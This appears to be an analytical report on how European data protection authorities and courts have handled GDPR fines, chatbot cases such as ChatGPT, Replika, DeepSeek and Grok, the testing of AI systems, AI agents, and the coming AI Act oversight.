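A company can challenge an authority's decision in a national court, where its lawyers will look for every weakness in the authority's work. Court rulings are therefore a good test of the quality of that work, at least for large cases. But a court may rule against the authority either because the company's conduct was lawful or only because the authority skipped a step before imposing the penalty, which does not undo the breach.

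| Case | Time from decision to ruling | Was the conduct lawful? | Penalty or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon advertising, Luxembourg | 4 years 8 months | Mostly not | €746 million fine annulled |
| Amazon warehouses, France | 2 years | Monitoring yes, storage no | Fine cut from €32 million to €15 million |
| Criteo, France | 2 years 9 months | No | €40 million fine upheld |
| TikTok, Ireland | 1 year 1 month | No | Order sent back to the authority |
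| Jobseeker scoring, Austria | 5 years 1 month | Yes | Ban annulled |

### Why Amazon's advertising fine fell

In July 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million for using people's data to target advertisements without a valid legal basis. Amazon had relied on its "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent. A lower court rejected Amazon's challenge in March 2025 (CNPD, 2025). On 12 March 2026 the Administrative Court annulled the fine.

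The court agreed that Amazon had broken the law by processing personal data without a valid legal basis, informing people poorly and falling short on their rights to see, correct and erase their data. PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) describes what the authority had done wrong.

The CNPD's main mistake was to fine Amazon without first asking whether the company was sufficiently at fault to be fined. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice had held that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. A company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realise this. The CNPD had accepted in 2021 that Amazon did not break the law on purpose and had assessed its own compliance in good faith, but it treated this only as a reason for a lower fine.

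The CNPD had also imposed the fine without first considering whether an order or a reprimand would be enough. In its final decision, it accused Amazon of separately breaching the right to object, a charge Amazon had not had a chance to answer during the investigation. The court dropped that charge.

The mistake about fault was partly bad luck, because the Court of Justice explained the requirement more than two years after the fine. Even the lower court upheld the fine 15 months after that explanation. The other two mistakes were easier to avoid, and avoiding them required no technical skill. A few paragraphs comparing a fine with milder measures, and a letter to Amazon about the extra charge, might have been enough.

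The CNPD may now impose a new fine if it finds that Amazon was negligent under the law and practice of the time. CNPD (2026) presents the ruling as a success on substance, which is fair as far as the breaches are concerned. But the regulator must decide the penalty again, almost five years after its original decision.

### Scanners in French warehouses

France's cut to another Amazon fine is more relevant to automated decisions, because it concerned software that monitors workers. CNIL inspected the offices and two warehouses of Amazon France Logistique in November 2019 and fined the company €32 million in December 2023. Workers there use handheld scanners, and Amazon calculated three indicators from the scans:

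- One flagged a worker who stored two items less than 1.25 seconds apart.
- One recorded when a scanner had been idle for more than ten minutes.
- One recorded idle time just before and after breaks.

CNIL considered all three too intrusive. In December 2025 the Conseil d'État ruled them lawful because they did not go beyond what Amazon legitimately needed or excessively restrict workers' rights, according to *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest from ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's highest administrative courts. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court accepted that the 1.25-second indicator served to find items stored wrongly and did not force anyone to work at a certain speed. The ten-minute threshold also did not apply to shorter pauses.

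The court still found that Amazon had broken the law by keeping all the indicators for 31 days without showing why it needed each one for that long. The court called this serious negligence. Amazon had not contested some smaller breaches, such as giving temporary workers inadequate information and poorly securing its video surveillance software.

CNIL therefore lost on the substance of its main accusation, while the CNPD did not. The court and CNIL seem to have agreed on how the indicators worked but disagreed about what they meant for workers, a question that good technical inspection does not settle. Evidence of how managers used the indicators might have helped, such as how often they warned or dismissed someone because of an idle scanner.

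### Criteo and the burden of proof

Criteo, a French advertising company, uses cookies to follow people across websites and show them products they may buy. The campaign groups noyb and Privacy International complained in December 2018 (noyb, 2026). CNIL fined the company €40 million in June 2023, and the Conseil d'État upheld the full amount on 4 March 2026.

Criteo argued that its data was not personal because it knew people only by code numbers and had no key linking the numbers to names. The court held that Criteo linked each number to so much information, including locations and purchases, that it could identify at least some people without disproportionate effort. The court also confirmed that Criteo could not prove that people had consented to tracking. When people asked Criteo to erase their data, it stopped showing them personalised advertisements but kept the data to improve its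 algorithms.

PPC Land's *France's top court upholds Criteo's €40m GDPR fine* (2026) reports an objection from Peter Craddock, a data lawyer. The court found only that some people were identifiable, yet it justified the fine partly by the 370 million identifiers Criteo held. Craddock suggests that regulators test a random sample to see how many identifiers lead to a person. Such a test would be a good use of an authority's engineers, though the result might not change much. If only one identifier in ten led to a person, the case would still concern 37 million identifiers.

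Criteo lost on consent because it had to prove that people had agreed. TikTok lost in Ireland because it similarly had to show that users' data would be adequately protected when staff in China accessed it. In June 2026, the Irish High Court held that the authority did not have to investigate Chinese law itself and only had to find a gap in TikTok's own assessment, according to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. Amazon's 31-day storage failed on the same principle.

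Choosing the remedy takes more work. The same Irish court told the authority to reconsider its corrective orders because the authority had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted, and had concluded without explanation that TikTok's technical safeguards did not justify a milder approach. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reports that the early June ruling left the €530 million fine standing, but the court dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June (Mulcahy, 2026, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*).

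Austria's ban on scoring jobseekers was the only one of the five cases that depended on Article 22. Although the burden of proof favoured the regulator, the ban was overturned because the employment service could point to real safeguards for its advisers' role. A missing legal basis is easier to establish than a lack of human involvement. In *Nice* (January 2026), the Conseil d'État ruled that the city could not use algorithms to analyse images from cameras at school entrances, because French law permits the cameras but does not authorise this kind of analysis. The court did not need to decide how accurate the software was.

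### Is 40% of the money in doubt?

In May 2026 Alliance Risk, a firm that advises on cyber risk, calculated that courts had annulled or were still considering nearly 40% of all GDPR fines by value. PPC Land (2026) gives the figures behind the claim. Of €7.1 billion in fines, about €2.8 billion counts as annulled or contested:

- €761 million annulled in March 2026, made up of the Amazon fine and a €15 million fine against OpenAI.
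- €2.086 billion under appeal, made up of three fines against Meta and one against TikTok.

Annulled fines make up 11% of the total, and fines still under appeal make up 29%. Combining the two figures is misleading because authorities may still win the pending appeals. Companies have good reason to appeal a huge fine even if they expect to lose, and the rulings on Criteo and TikTok show that authorities often win on the main points.

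The 11% also comes almost entirely from Amazon's fine, which makes up 98% of the annulled money. The CNPD could still impose a new fine on Amazon. By number, the two annulments are less than 0.1% of the 2,879 fines and other enforcement actions that Alliance Risk counted.

But the 40% figure greatly understates how much money is under appeal, because Alliance Risk counted only four appeals. Ireland's Data Protection Commission listed 12 as of 20 April 2026, worth €4.018 billion. The eight that Alliance Risk left out include appeals against LinkedIn's €310 million fine and several fines against Meta, TikTok and WhatsApp.

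| What is counted | Share of all fines by value |
|---|---|
| Annulled fines only | 11% |
| Alliance Risk's annulled and contested fines | 40% |
| The same, with all 12 Irish appeals | 67% |
| The same, with Uber's fine of August 2026 | 71% |

Uber has appealed its fine of nearly €825 million. Including the fine raises the contested share, because it adds the same sum to the contested amount and the total, and lowers the annulled share from 11% to just under 10%. Neither change is evidence about the quality of the Dutch decision. Appeals in countries other than Ireland and the Netherlands would raise the contested share further.

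The €7.1 billion total is also uncertain. Alliance Risk says Ireland's €4.04 billion is 66% of all fines, which implies a total of about €6.1 billion. Part of the difference is again the Amazon fine, which the firm's main source, GDPR Enforcement Tracker, now lists at €0 (*ETid 778*). Adding that fine back to the €6.1 billion would raise Alliance Risk's 40% only to about 41%.

One could instead count only fines on which a court has ruled. The two Amazon fines, Criteo's and OpenAI's add up to €833 million, of which courts left €55 million, or 7%, in place. Without the Luxembourg case, the share rises to 63%. Four cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and they are not a random sample. According to PPC Land, for example, the warehouse case was the only recent one in which the Conseil d'État reduced a CNIL fine instead of confirming it.

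### Half a percent paid

Ireland's authority had imposed 35 fines totalling €4,038,254,500 by 20 April 2026. Organisations had paid 21 of them (60%), but the authority had collected about €20.1 million, or 0.5% of the total amount.

| Status | Fines | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018.1 million |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €0.1 million |

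The fines paid are mostly small and were imposed on organisations such as universities, councils and a credit union. One €17 million fine against Meta makes up 85% of the money collected. All ten fines above €17 million are under appeal.

The delay arises because, under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, even if nobody appeals. The authority cannot collect the fine while an appeal is pending. Once the court confirms it, the organisation has 28 days to pay. The money goes to the Irish state, so defending a fine for years adds nothing to the authority's own budget.

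The share of fines paid has since fallen slightly. By September 2026, fines totalled about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports that Google went to court in November over a fine for how it used location data. A week later, the newspaper's *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026) reported that the dating app had also gone to court over its fine.

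Collection figures are easy to misread. RTÉ (2026), Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that organisations had paid only €75,000 of the €785,000 in fines imposed in 2020, but the authority's list shows all six of those fines as collected. RTÉ's figures probably show the money received in each year, whichever year the fines were imposed. Its €800,000 for 2021 equals the remaining €710,000 from 2020 plus a €90,000 fine from March 2021. The 0.5% share collected in Ireland also does not apply to the rest of Europe, where different payment rules and smaller cases may produce a much higher share.

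A large company can earn money by delaying payment of a fine. Meta has been contesting a €1.2 billion fine since 2023. If it can earn 3% a year on that sum and owes no interest, each year of delay earns it €36 million. That would cover substantial legal fees and is more than the Irish authority's annual budget of about €30 million.

The authority has to defend its decisions against such companies with the same staff it needs for new investigations. TikTok appealed on 11 grounds, and the parties in the Criteo case filed written submissions for two years. Court awards for legal costs are a poor measure of this burden. In the warehouse case, Amazon asked for only €10,000 from CNIL, while the fine was €32 million. In Ireland, even small fines take up court time, because the authority has to ask a judge to confirm fines that are uncontested. It collected one fine of €1,500 from a charity, and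 the court application may well have cost more than that.

### A company out of reach

The American company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition database that police use to identify people. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying an order to stop collecting data about people in France. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million.

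Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that the GDPR does not apply to it. Authorities can't easily collect fines from an American company with no EU office, because American courts do not normally enforce foreign governments' fines. Clearview missed the deadline to object to the Dutch fine, so it can no longer appeal. A count like Alliance Risk's would make that fine look safe because nobody is contesting it, even though it is hard to collect.

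Clearview did appeal in Britain, where the ICO fined it just over £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned both the fine and the order in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that this exception did not protect a private company selling them a service. After more than three years of dispute over whether the law applied, the case went back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

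Fines work better against a company with offices, customers and money in Europe. Criteo is based in France, so it could not simply ignore CNIL. Authorities could also act against local users of a foreign system, such as a police force that searches Clearview's database, but that would not remove anyone's face from it.

### Do orders do more than fines?

Amazon never had to pay the €746 million, but it changed its system. By the hearing in January 2026, it had stopped relying on legitimate interests and was asking users for consent, as CMS also notes. The CNPD accepted that the new approach complied with the law, so the court saw no need to rule further on the order.

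The order alone does not explain the change. A judge had suspended it in December 2021, so Amazon could probably have waited longer. Rulings and fines against other companies had meanwhile weakened the same legal argument, and the threat of the fine may also have contributed. Still, the change benefited the people whose data Amazon used more than a payment to the Luxembourg state would have.

Courts can also delay orders. Ireland's authority ordered TikTok to suspend data transfers to China unless it made them lawful within six months. The High Court paused the order in November 2025. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, the judge reasoned that TikTok had strong evidence of the losses it would suffer, while the harm to users' rights was far from certain. The Supreme Court upheld the pause in April 2026, according to Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok in its dispute*.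 After the High Court sent the order back, the authority said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue fresh sanctions, Halpin reports in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*. The transfers could therefore continue more than a year after the authority had found them unlawful.

The judge's comparison generally favours companies, because a company can calculate what it would lose by switching off a system, while the harm to users is spread over millions of people and hard to prove. An authority that had tested a scoring model could tell the judge how many people the model would wrongly refuse during the appeal, but without such tests only the company would have figures to present.

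Where a system clearly changed, the organisation had other reasons to comply with the order. Austria's employment service was a public body that had not fully launched its program, and Amazon found another way to run its advertising business. TikTok, by contrast, said the suspension would cause it serious losses, and Clearview's entire product was the database that authorities wanted it to change.

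Unlike fines, orders can protect people who never complained. Meta argued in Ireland that an authority investigating an individual complaint could not impose measures for all users without opening a separate investigation of its own. The High Court rejected this argument in May 2026, finding no support for it in the structure of the GDPR, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). The ruling does not bind Austria's authority, which banned KSV1870 from scoring one customer for automated decisions, but under the same reading of the GDPR it could have protected everyone KSV1870 scores that way.

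## How the same authorities handled general-purpose AI

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by March 2023 the chatbot had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. Until then, data protection authorities had dealt mostly with software that scores or ranks people, so their chatbot cases are the closest available test of whether the skills they gained from that work carry over to stronger systems.

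None of the five main cases, on ChatGPT, Replika, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok, relied on Article 22, the rule on automated decisions. A chatbot that answers questions doesn't usually make decisions such as refusing someone a loan, although a bank could use the same model to make them. The cases therefore show more about how authorities examine a model than about how they would apply Article 22 to one.

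### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, potentially including 440 in Italy. Italy's authority, the Garante, learned of this from the press. On 30 March it temporarily prohibited OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there.

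The bug prompted the order, but the Garante had wider concerns, which it set out in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had trained its models on people's data without properly telling them and with no evident legal basis. ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and nothing stopped young children from using it.

On 11 April the authority offered to suspend the block if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven, and Italians regained access that day. The main changes were:

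- OpenAI published a notice about training and linked to it where people would see it before signing up.
- It gave people a form to object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT.
- It named its legitimate interests as the legal ground for training, after the authority had ruled out a contract with users.
- It asked for users' dates of birth, refused accounts to children under 13 and required older teenagers to confirm that a parent had agreed.

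False statements were harder to fix. OpenAI said it tried to correct an error about a person through further training and, if that failed, filtered the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. Filtering hides the error but may leave it in the model.

The age check was also weak, since a child can type in a false date of birth. The authority wanted a stronger check by the end of September 2023, and OpenAI hired Yoti, a company that could estimate a user's age from a selfie. OpenAI gave the error as 1.79 years, so a 12-year-old could still easily pass as 13.

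### A fine for records and notices

The investigation continued for another year and a half. The authority decided on 2 November 2024 to fine OpenAI €15 million, and announced the fine on 20 December. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It had found five breaches:

- OpenAI reported the March 2023 bug to Ireland's authority but not to Italy's.
- It could not show that it had chosen a legal ground for training before it launched ChatGPT. It dated the first draft of its assessment to February 2023, almost three months after the launch.
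- Its privacy notice was only in English and did not explain the training.
- It had no age checks before the block.
- It ran an earlier information campaign, one of the nine conditions, without agreeing the content with the authority.

The evidence came from two rounds of written questions, OpenAI's documents and public notices, and a hearing. The decision describes no tests of the models by the authority's own staff. The authority asked good technical questions, but when it asked whether OpenAI used software to detect names and places in its training text, OpenAI referred it to an earlier answer about general safeguards. The authority also had only OpenAI's word that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

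Britain's recruitment audits had the same weakness, but it made little difference to these five breaches. A company that must prove it chose a legal ground in time can lose because of the date on a draft, regardless of how its model works.

Three questions about the model itself remained undecided:

- Can legitimate interests justify training on web pages about people who never used ChatGPT?
- Do ChatGPT's false statements about people breach the duty to keep personal data accurate?
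- Does the trained model contain personal data at all? OpenAI said at the hearing that the model is not a database but consists of strings of numbers and code. The authority recorded this argument without ruling on it.

The authority sent the first two questions to Ireland because it considered those possible breaches to be continuing, and it kept the breaches that had already ended. It therefore ruled mostly on paperwork and referred to Ireland the questions that would have required it to understand the model.

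### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI registered an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, four days after the bug, but the Irish authority did not recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that registration alone was not enough because a company needs real and stable activity in the country. The recognition made the Irish authority the lead authority for OpenAI under the one-stop shop, 20 days after Italy had formally charged the company.

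On 18 March 2026, a Rome court annulled the Italian decision. The court held that the authority should have handed over the case in February 2024 because it had not yet made a final decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The authority argued that Italy still had jurisdiction over breaches completed before then. The court rejected this, partly because a judge would then have to examine a breach to determine which authority was allowed to examine it. The court also noted that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

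The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections. It did not decide whether any of the breaches had occurred, or whether the GDPR applied to ChatGPT from its launch. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm calls the result a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits, though it expects Ireland to take up the issues.

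That description fits the fine, but OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the media campaign, so the ruling could not affect the notices, objection form and age checks introduced in 2023. The court also accepted that Italy had opened the case lawfully. The quick intervention therefore achieved more for users than the long investigation that followed.

The annulment is harder to repair than the annulment of Amazon's fine in Luxembourg, where the same regulator can decide again. Italy's regulator can't correct its mistake with a better-argued penalty, because only the lead authority may now impose one. The ruling also gives a foreign AI company under investigation a reason to set up in the EU country whose authority it prefers before there is a final decision.

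Canada's regulators did reach a conclusion on the substance, finding in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Their investigation took about three years, even though they had no lead authority to defer to.

### Replika and DeepSeek

Italy's authority had blocked another chatbot, Replika, almost two months before it blocked ChatGPT. Replika, made by the American company Luka, acts as a virtual friend or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023, the authority prohibited Luka from using Italians' data because it was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people.

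In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million because the company had not properly identified its legal grounds for processing personal data, its privacy notice was inadequate and it had not checked users' ages. Luka later added an age check, which the authority found deficient. The authority opened a separate investigation into the AI model behind the service, including its training. As with ChatGPT, it dealt first with what it could establish from the sign-up process and the company's documents.

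Italy acted fastest against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 its data protection authority asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this answer completely insufficient and blocked them on 30 January. It did not need to examine the model, because the companies had rejected its jurisdiction.

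When the company has no EU office, a regulator depends on others to enforce such a block. In June 2025, Berlin's authority reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because of its data transfers to China. South Korea had more success with DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there and then changed its practices.

### Meta AI and Grok

Ireland's authority is the lead regulator for Meta and X, and it has mostly relied on negotiation. In 2024 Meta planned to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. noyb complained in 11 countries on 6 June. Eight days later, Meta paused the plan at the Irish authority's request.

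Meta started the training in May 2025, after making its notices clearer, simplifying the objection form, giving people more time to object and adding measures to filter personal details. The authority asked it to report in October on how well these measures worked. Shortly before the training began, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop it.

Here the authority examined the training data and the company's plans for it. Acting before training has a large advantage, because a company can leave a post out of a dataset much more easily than it can remove what a model has learned from that post.

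X had already begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot offered on X, when the authority went to the Irish High Court in August 2024. X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and later made this commitment permanent. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into whether X could lawfully train Grok on public posts.

It opened another in February 2026, after users found that Grok could turn ordinary photos of real people, reportedly including minors, into sexualised images (Privacy International, *Collateral Damage*, 2026). Because this inquiry concerns what the system produces, investigators have more reason to test the system themselves. Italy's authority instead warned users of Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that making and sharing such content without consent could be a crime and a serious breach of people's rights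 (Garante, 2026). It also called on providers to design safer services.

| Case | First restriction | What the authority mainly examined | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Block, March 2023 | Notices, records of legal grounds, age checks | Fine annulled, March 2026 |
| Replika, Italy | Block, February 2023 | Notices, legal grounds, age checks | €5 million fine and a new investigation of the model, 2025 |
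| DeepSeek, Italy | Block, January 2025 | The companies' answers and notices | Investigation opened with the block |
| Meta AI, Ireland | Pause, June 2024 | Planned training data, notices, objection form | Training began, May 2025 |
| Grok, Ireland | Suspension, August 2024 | Training data, later also generated images | Two inquiries and a further pause, November 2026 |

### When a model counts as anonymous

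During its dispute with Meta, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common European position. The EDPB answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

The first issue was whether a trained model still contains personal data. If it does not, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, though it still applies to the data that people type in. Hamburg's authority had argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. The EDPB took a more cautious view and said that authorities must decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone could reasonably use:

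- extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- obtaining such data through questions to the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The company has to document why its model meets this standard, for example with the results of simulated attacks. Suppose an investigator takes 10,000 training pages that contain a private phone number, gives the model the text before each number and gets the correct number 12 times. That is only 0.12%, but if the training data held 50 million such pages, the same rate would expose 60,000 numbers. The opinion sets no numerical threshold, so the authority would have to judge whether this is too many. Even a lower rate would not show that the model meets the standard, because a different attack might extract more.

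The EDPB also considered what happens if a company trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authority must assess case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. If another company deploys the model, the EDPB expects it to check, in appropriate depth, how the developer trained it. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not by itself make later use of the model unlawful. An authority can still punish the training and, if proportionate, order the company to delete the dataset or even the model.

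The same unlawful training could therefore lead to a fine or to the deletion of a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros, depending partly on how much personal data someone can extract from the model. CNIL's PANAME project develops tests to measure this, but an authority without such tools would have to rely on the company's own results. The opinion does not cover automated decisions or profiling, so it gives no guidance on how Article 22 applies to a general-purpose model.

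The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate national investigations of ChatGPT. In a May 2024 report, the taskforce concluded that warning users about unreliable answers is useful but does not release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy. In February 2025, the EDPB extended the taskforce's remit to the enforcement of data protection law on AI more generally, and decided to create a quick response team for urgent cases. A shared team could save small authorities from each having to learn how a new model works, but the lead authority, not the team, still decides each case.

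### Testing a system without a fixed rule

An investigator can examine an ordinary loan-scoring model by checking its inputs, the weight given to each, and the score above which the bank refuses the loan. For the paired test, which compares two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, the investigator needs to run each application only once.

Now suppose the bank gives the application to a large language model and asks whether to approve it. The model has billions of numerical parameters and no line that sets the weight given to income. It may also give different answers to the same application, because such systems usually generate text partly at random. Adding "be cautious" to the bank's instructions could also change the result for many people.

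The investigator can still swap the applicant's sex, but has to run each version many times. If the model refuses the man in 30% of runs and the woman in 36%, the investigator needs about 960 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. These runs cost little once the authority has access to the system. Choosing which applications to test is harder, because a model may treat the man and the woman fairly on one application but not on the next.

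Explanations from a language model are also less reliable. The EU's Court of Justice requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A language model can write a clear reason for any refusal, but that reason may not be what produced the refusal. An investigator could test the explanation by changing the fact it cites. If the stated reason is low income and the model still refuses when the income is doubled, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

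Models also change quickly. The Italian investigation concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI had long replaced both in ChatGPT by the time the court ruled. A bank may not know that its supplier has updated a model. To deal with this, an authority could order the company at the start of an investigation to keep a copy of the version under investigation, along with its instructions and records of past answers. The conditions in the Italian authority's published decision on ChatGPT include no such requirement.

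### Finding the decision when an agent acts

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, databases and a web browser. Suppose a lender's agent reads an application, buys a credit score and searches the web for the applicant's employer. It finds a company with a similar name that has shut down, emails the applicant for a new payslip and closes her file when she doesn't reply within 48 hours.

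The applicant did not get a loan, although no single step in the process was a refusal. Article 22 can still apply because no human took part and the effect on her is the same as a refusal. An authority doesn't need to identify the exact moment of decision if the whole process was automatic.

Which step counts as the decision matters more if a clerk approves the last one. The clerk may see only "applicant did not supply documents", which is true, and not know that the agent confused two companies in a web search. To judge whether the clerk's involvement was meaningful, the authority would have to establish which earlier steps the clerk could see and question. The SCHUFA ruling may help, since it treats an earlier score as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to the mistaken search, but that would extend a ruling about a numerical score to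 a chain of actions.

Agents can make part of an investigation easier because they often log each search, message and tool they used, whereas a clerk rarely writes down what they considered. If the lender keeps no log, it will struggle to prove that anyone reviewed the case properly. But several companies, such as the lender, the agent's maker and the model's supplier, may each hold part of the record.

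Regulators' guidance is only beginning to address AI agents. The ICO published early views on agents in January 2026 and expected them to increase the number of automated decisions and make it harder to tell which company is responsible. Spain's authority published guidance on agents and data protection in February. Ireland's authority expects more cases involving agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

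The contents page of *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission's report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, gives a rough idea of the regulator's priorities. The report's observations on the technology take up about 19 pages, of which about seven cover legal grounds and one covers automated decisions.

The first Irish action on agents also concerned training data. In November 2026 the authority asked X to stop training its models on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report.

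On 4 December the authority said that several unnamed companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could read, but had now committed not to. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) points out that someone who writes to a friend may not know that the friend's agent can read the message. That person could hardly complain, so this is a good example of an authority acting on a breach that its victims can't see.

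The authority secured these commitments within weeks, before most of the planned training took place. However, it would have to examine what goes into the companies' training data to check compliance, and it does not explain in the statement how it will do that. The statement also does not cover whether an agent may make significant decisions about people.

### Weeks for access, years for lawfulness

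Authorities restricted DeepSeek two days after their first questions, Meta's training plan eight days after the complaints, and ChatGPT ten days after the bug. The fines came much later, 19 months after the block for ChatGPT and 26 months after the block for Replika. The Irish inquiry into Grok's training began in April 2025, eight months after X agreed to suspend the use of the posts.

The fast measures needed little technical work. Anyone could read ChatGPT's privacy notice or create an account without giving an age, and the authority only had to show enough risk to justify a temporary order. OpenAI also wanted its Italian users back, so it had a strong reason to negotiate. Acting quickly achieved less against DeepSeek, which denied that the law applied to it.

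Quick action also has drawbacks. Blocking a service takes it away from everyone in the country, including people who use it harmlessly, before the authority has established a breach. It also tends to produce changes that the authority can see from outside, such as a notice or a form. Once the company has made them, little pressure remains to answer harder questions about the model.

The slow investigations may still be worthwhile because some legal findings stay useful longer than technical ones. A finding about how often GPT-4 invented facts about people would be of little use now. But if Ireland's regulator decides whether legitimate interests can justify training on web pages about people who never used ChatGPT, the answer will matter for every later model trained the same way.

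## Does this record predict oversight of more capable AI?

The EU's AI Act gives most of the oversight of advanced AI to bodies other than data protection authorities. The authorities' experience with automated decisions therefore helps predict how that oversight will go only where those bodies face similar problems.

### Who oversees AI in December 2026

Under the AI Act, each EU country names "market surveillance authorities", a term from product safety law. They check AI systems already on sale or in use, and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, calls this division between national authorities and the Commission a hybrid model. By contrast, national authorities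 enforce the GDPR.

Since July 2026, the AI Office has also had exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ChatGPT should fall into this category. If a bank builds a loan assistant on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises the model, and the national financial supervisor will normally check the assistant. The data protection authority can still apply Article 22 to a loan refusal, so it could take three regulators to work out what happened to one rejected applicant.

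The AI Act also gives a supporting role to bodies that protect fundamental rights. These often include the data protection authority, though Latvia lists only its ombudsman. These bodies can request the documents that companies must keep about high-risk systems. If the documents aren't enough, they can ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical tests.

Many of the rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments separate from the proposal to change Article 22, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

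| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027, originally August 2026 |
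| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, originally August 2027 |

For at least another year, the woman whose bank refused her a loan has to rely mainly on the GDPR and consumer credit law. The high-risk rules should help people like her once they apply. A lender will have to assess how a scoring system could affect applicants' rights before using it, and then notify the market surveillance authority of the results on a template that the Commission is still drafting (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The authority would learn about the system without waiting for a complaint. These duties apply even when a clerk signs every refusal, because credit scoring counts as high-risk whether or not a person makes the final decision.

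Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who wants stricter rules could also object to the delay, because authorities will gain no experience of enforcing the high-risk rules before December 2027.

### Which countries are ready

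Governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the process, nine had clearly done so by 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two required types of authority, and six had appointed no authority.

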